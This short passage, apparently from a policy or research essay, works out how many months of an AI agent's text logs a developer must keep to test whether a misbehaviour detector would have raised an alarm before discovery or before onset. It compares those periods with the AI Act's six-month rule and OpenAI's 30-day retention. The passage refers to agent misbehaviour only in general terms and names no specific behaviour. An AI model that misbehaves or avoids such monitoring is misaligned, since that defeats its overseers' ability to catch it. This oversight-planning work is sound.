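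Measuring lead time requires keeping text for longer. If researchers discover misbehaviour seven months after its onset, they need only the last six months of text to test whether a detector would have raised an alarm six months before the discovery. They need 13 months of text to test whether there was any sign six months before onset. If they invent the detector a year after the discovery, the oldest of that text must survive for 25 months.

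If the developer saves the agent's history and a random set of controls from the same dates as soon as it discovers the case, 13 months of ordinary storage will be enough. That is more than twice the six months the AI Act will require for high-risk systems' logs, and about 13 times the 30 days OpenAI normally keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs.
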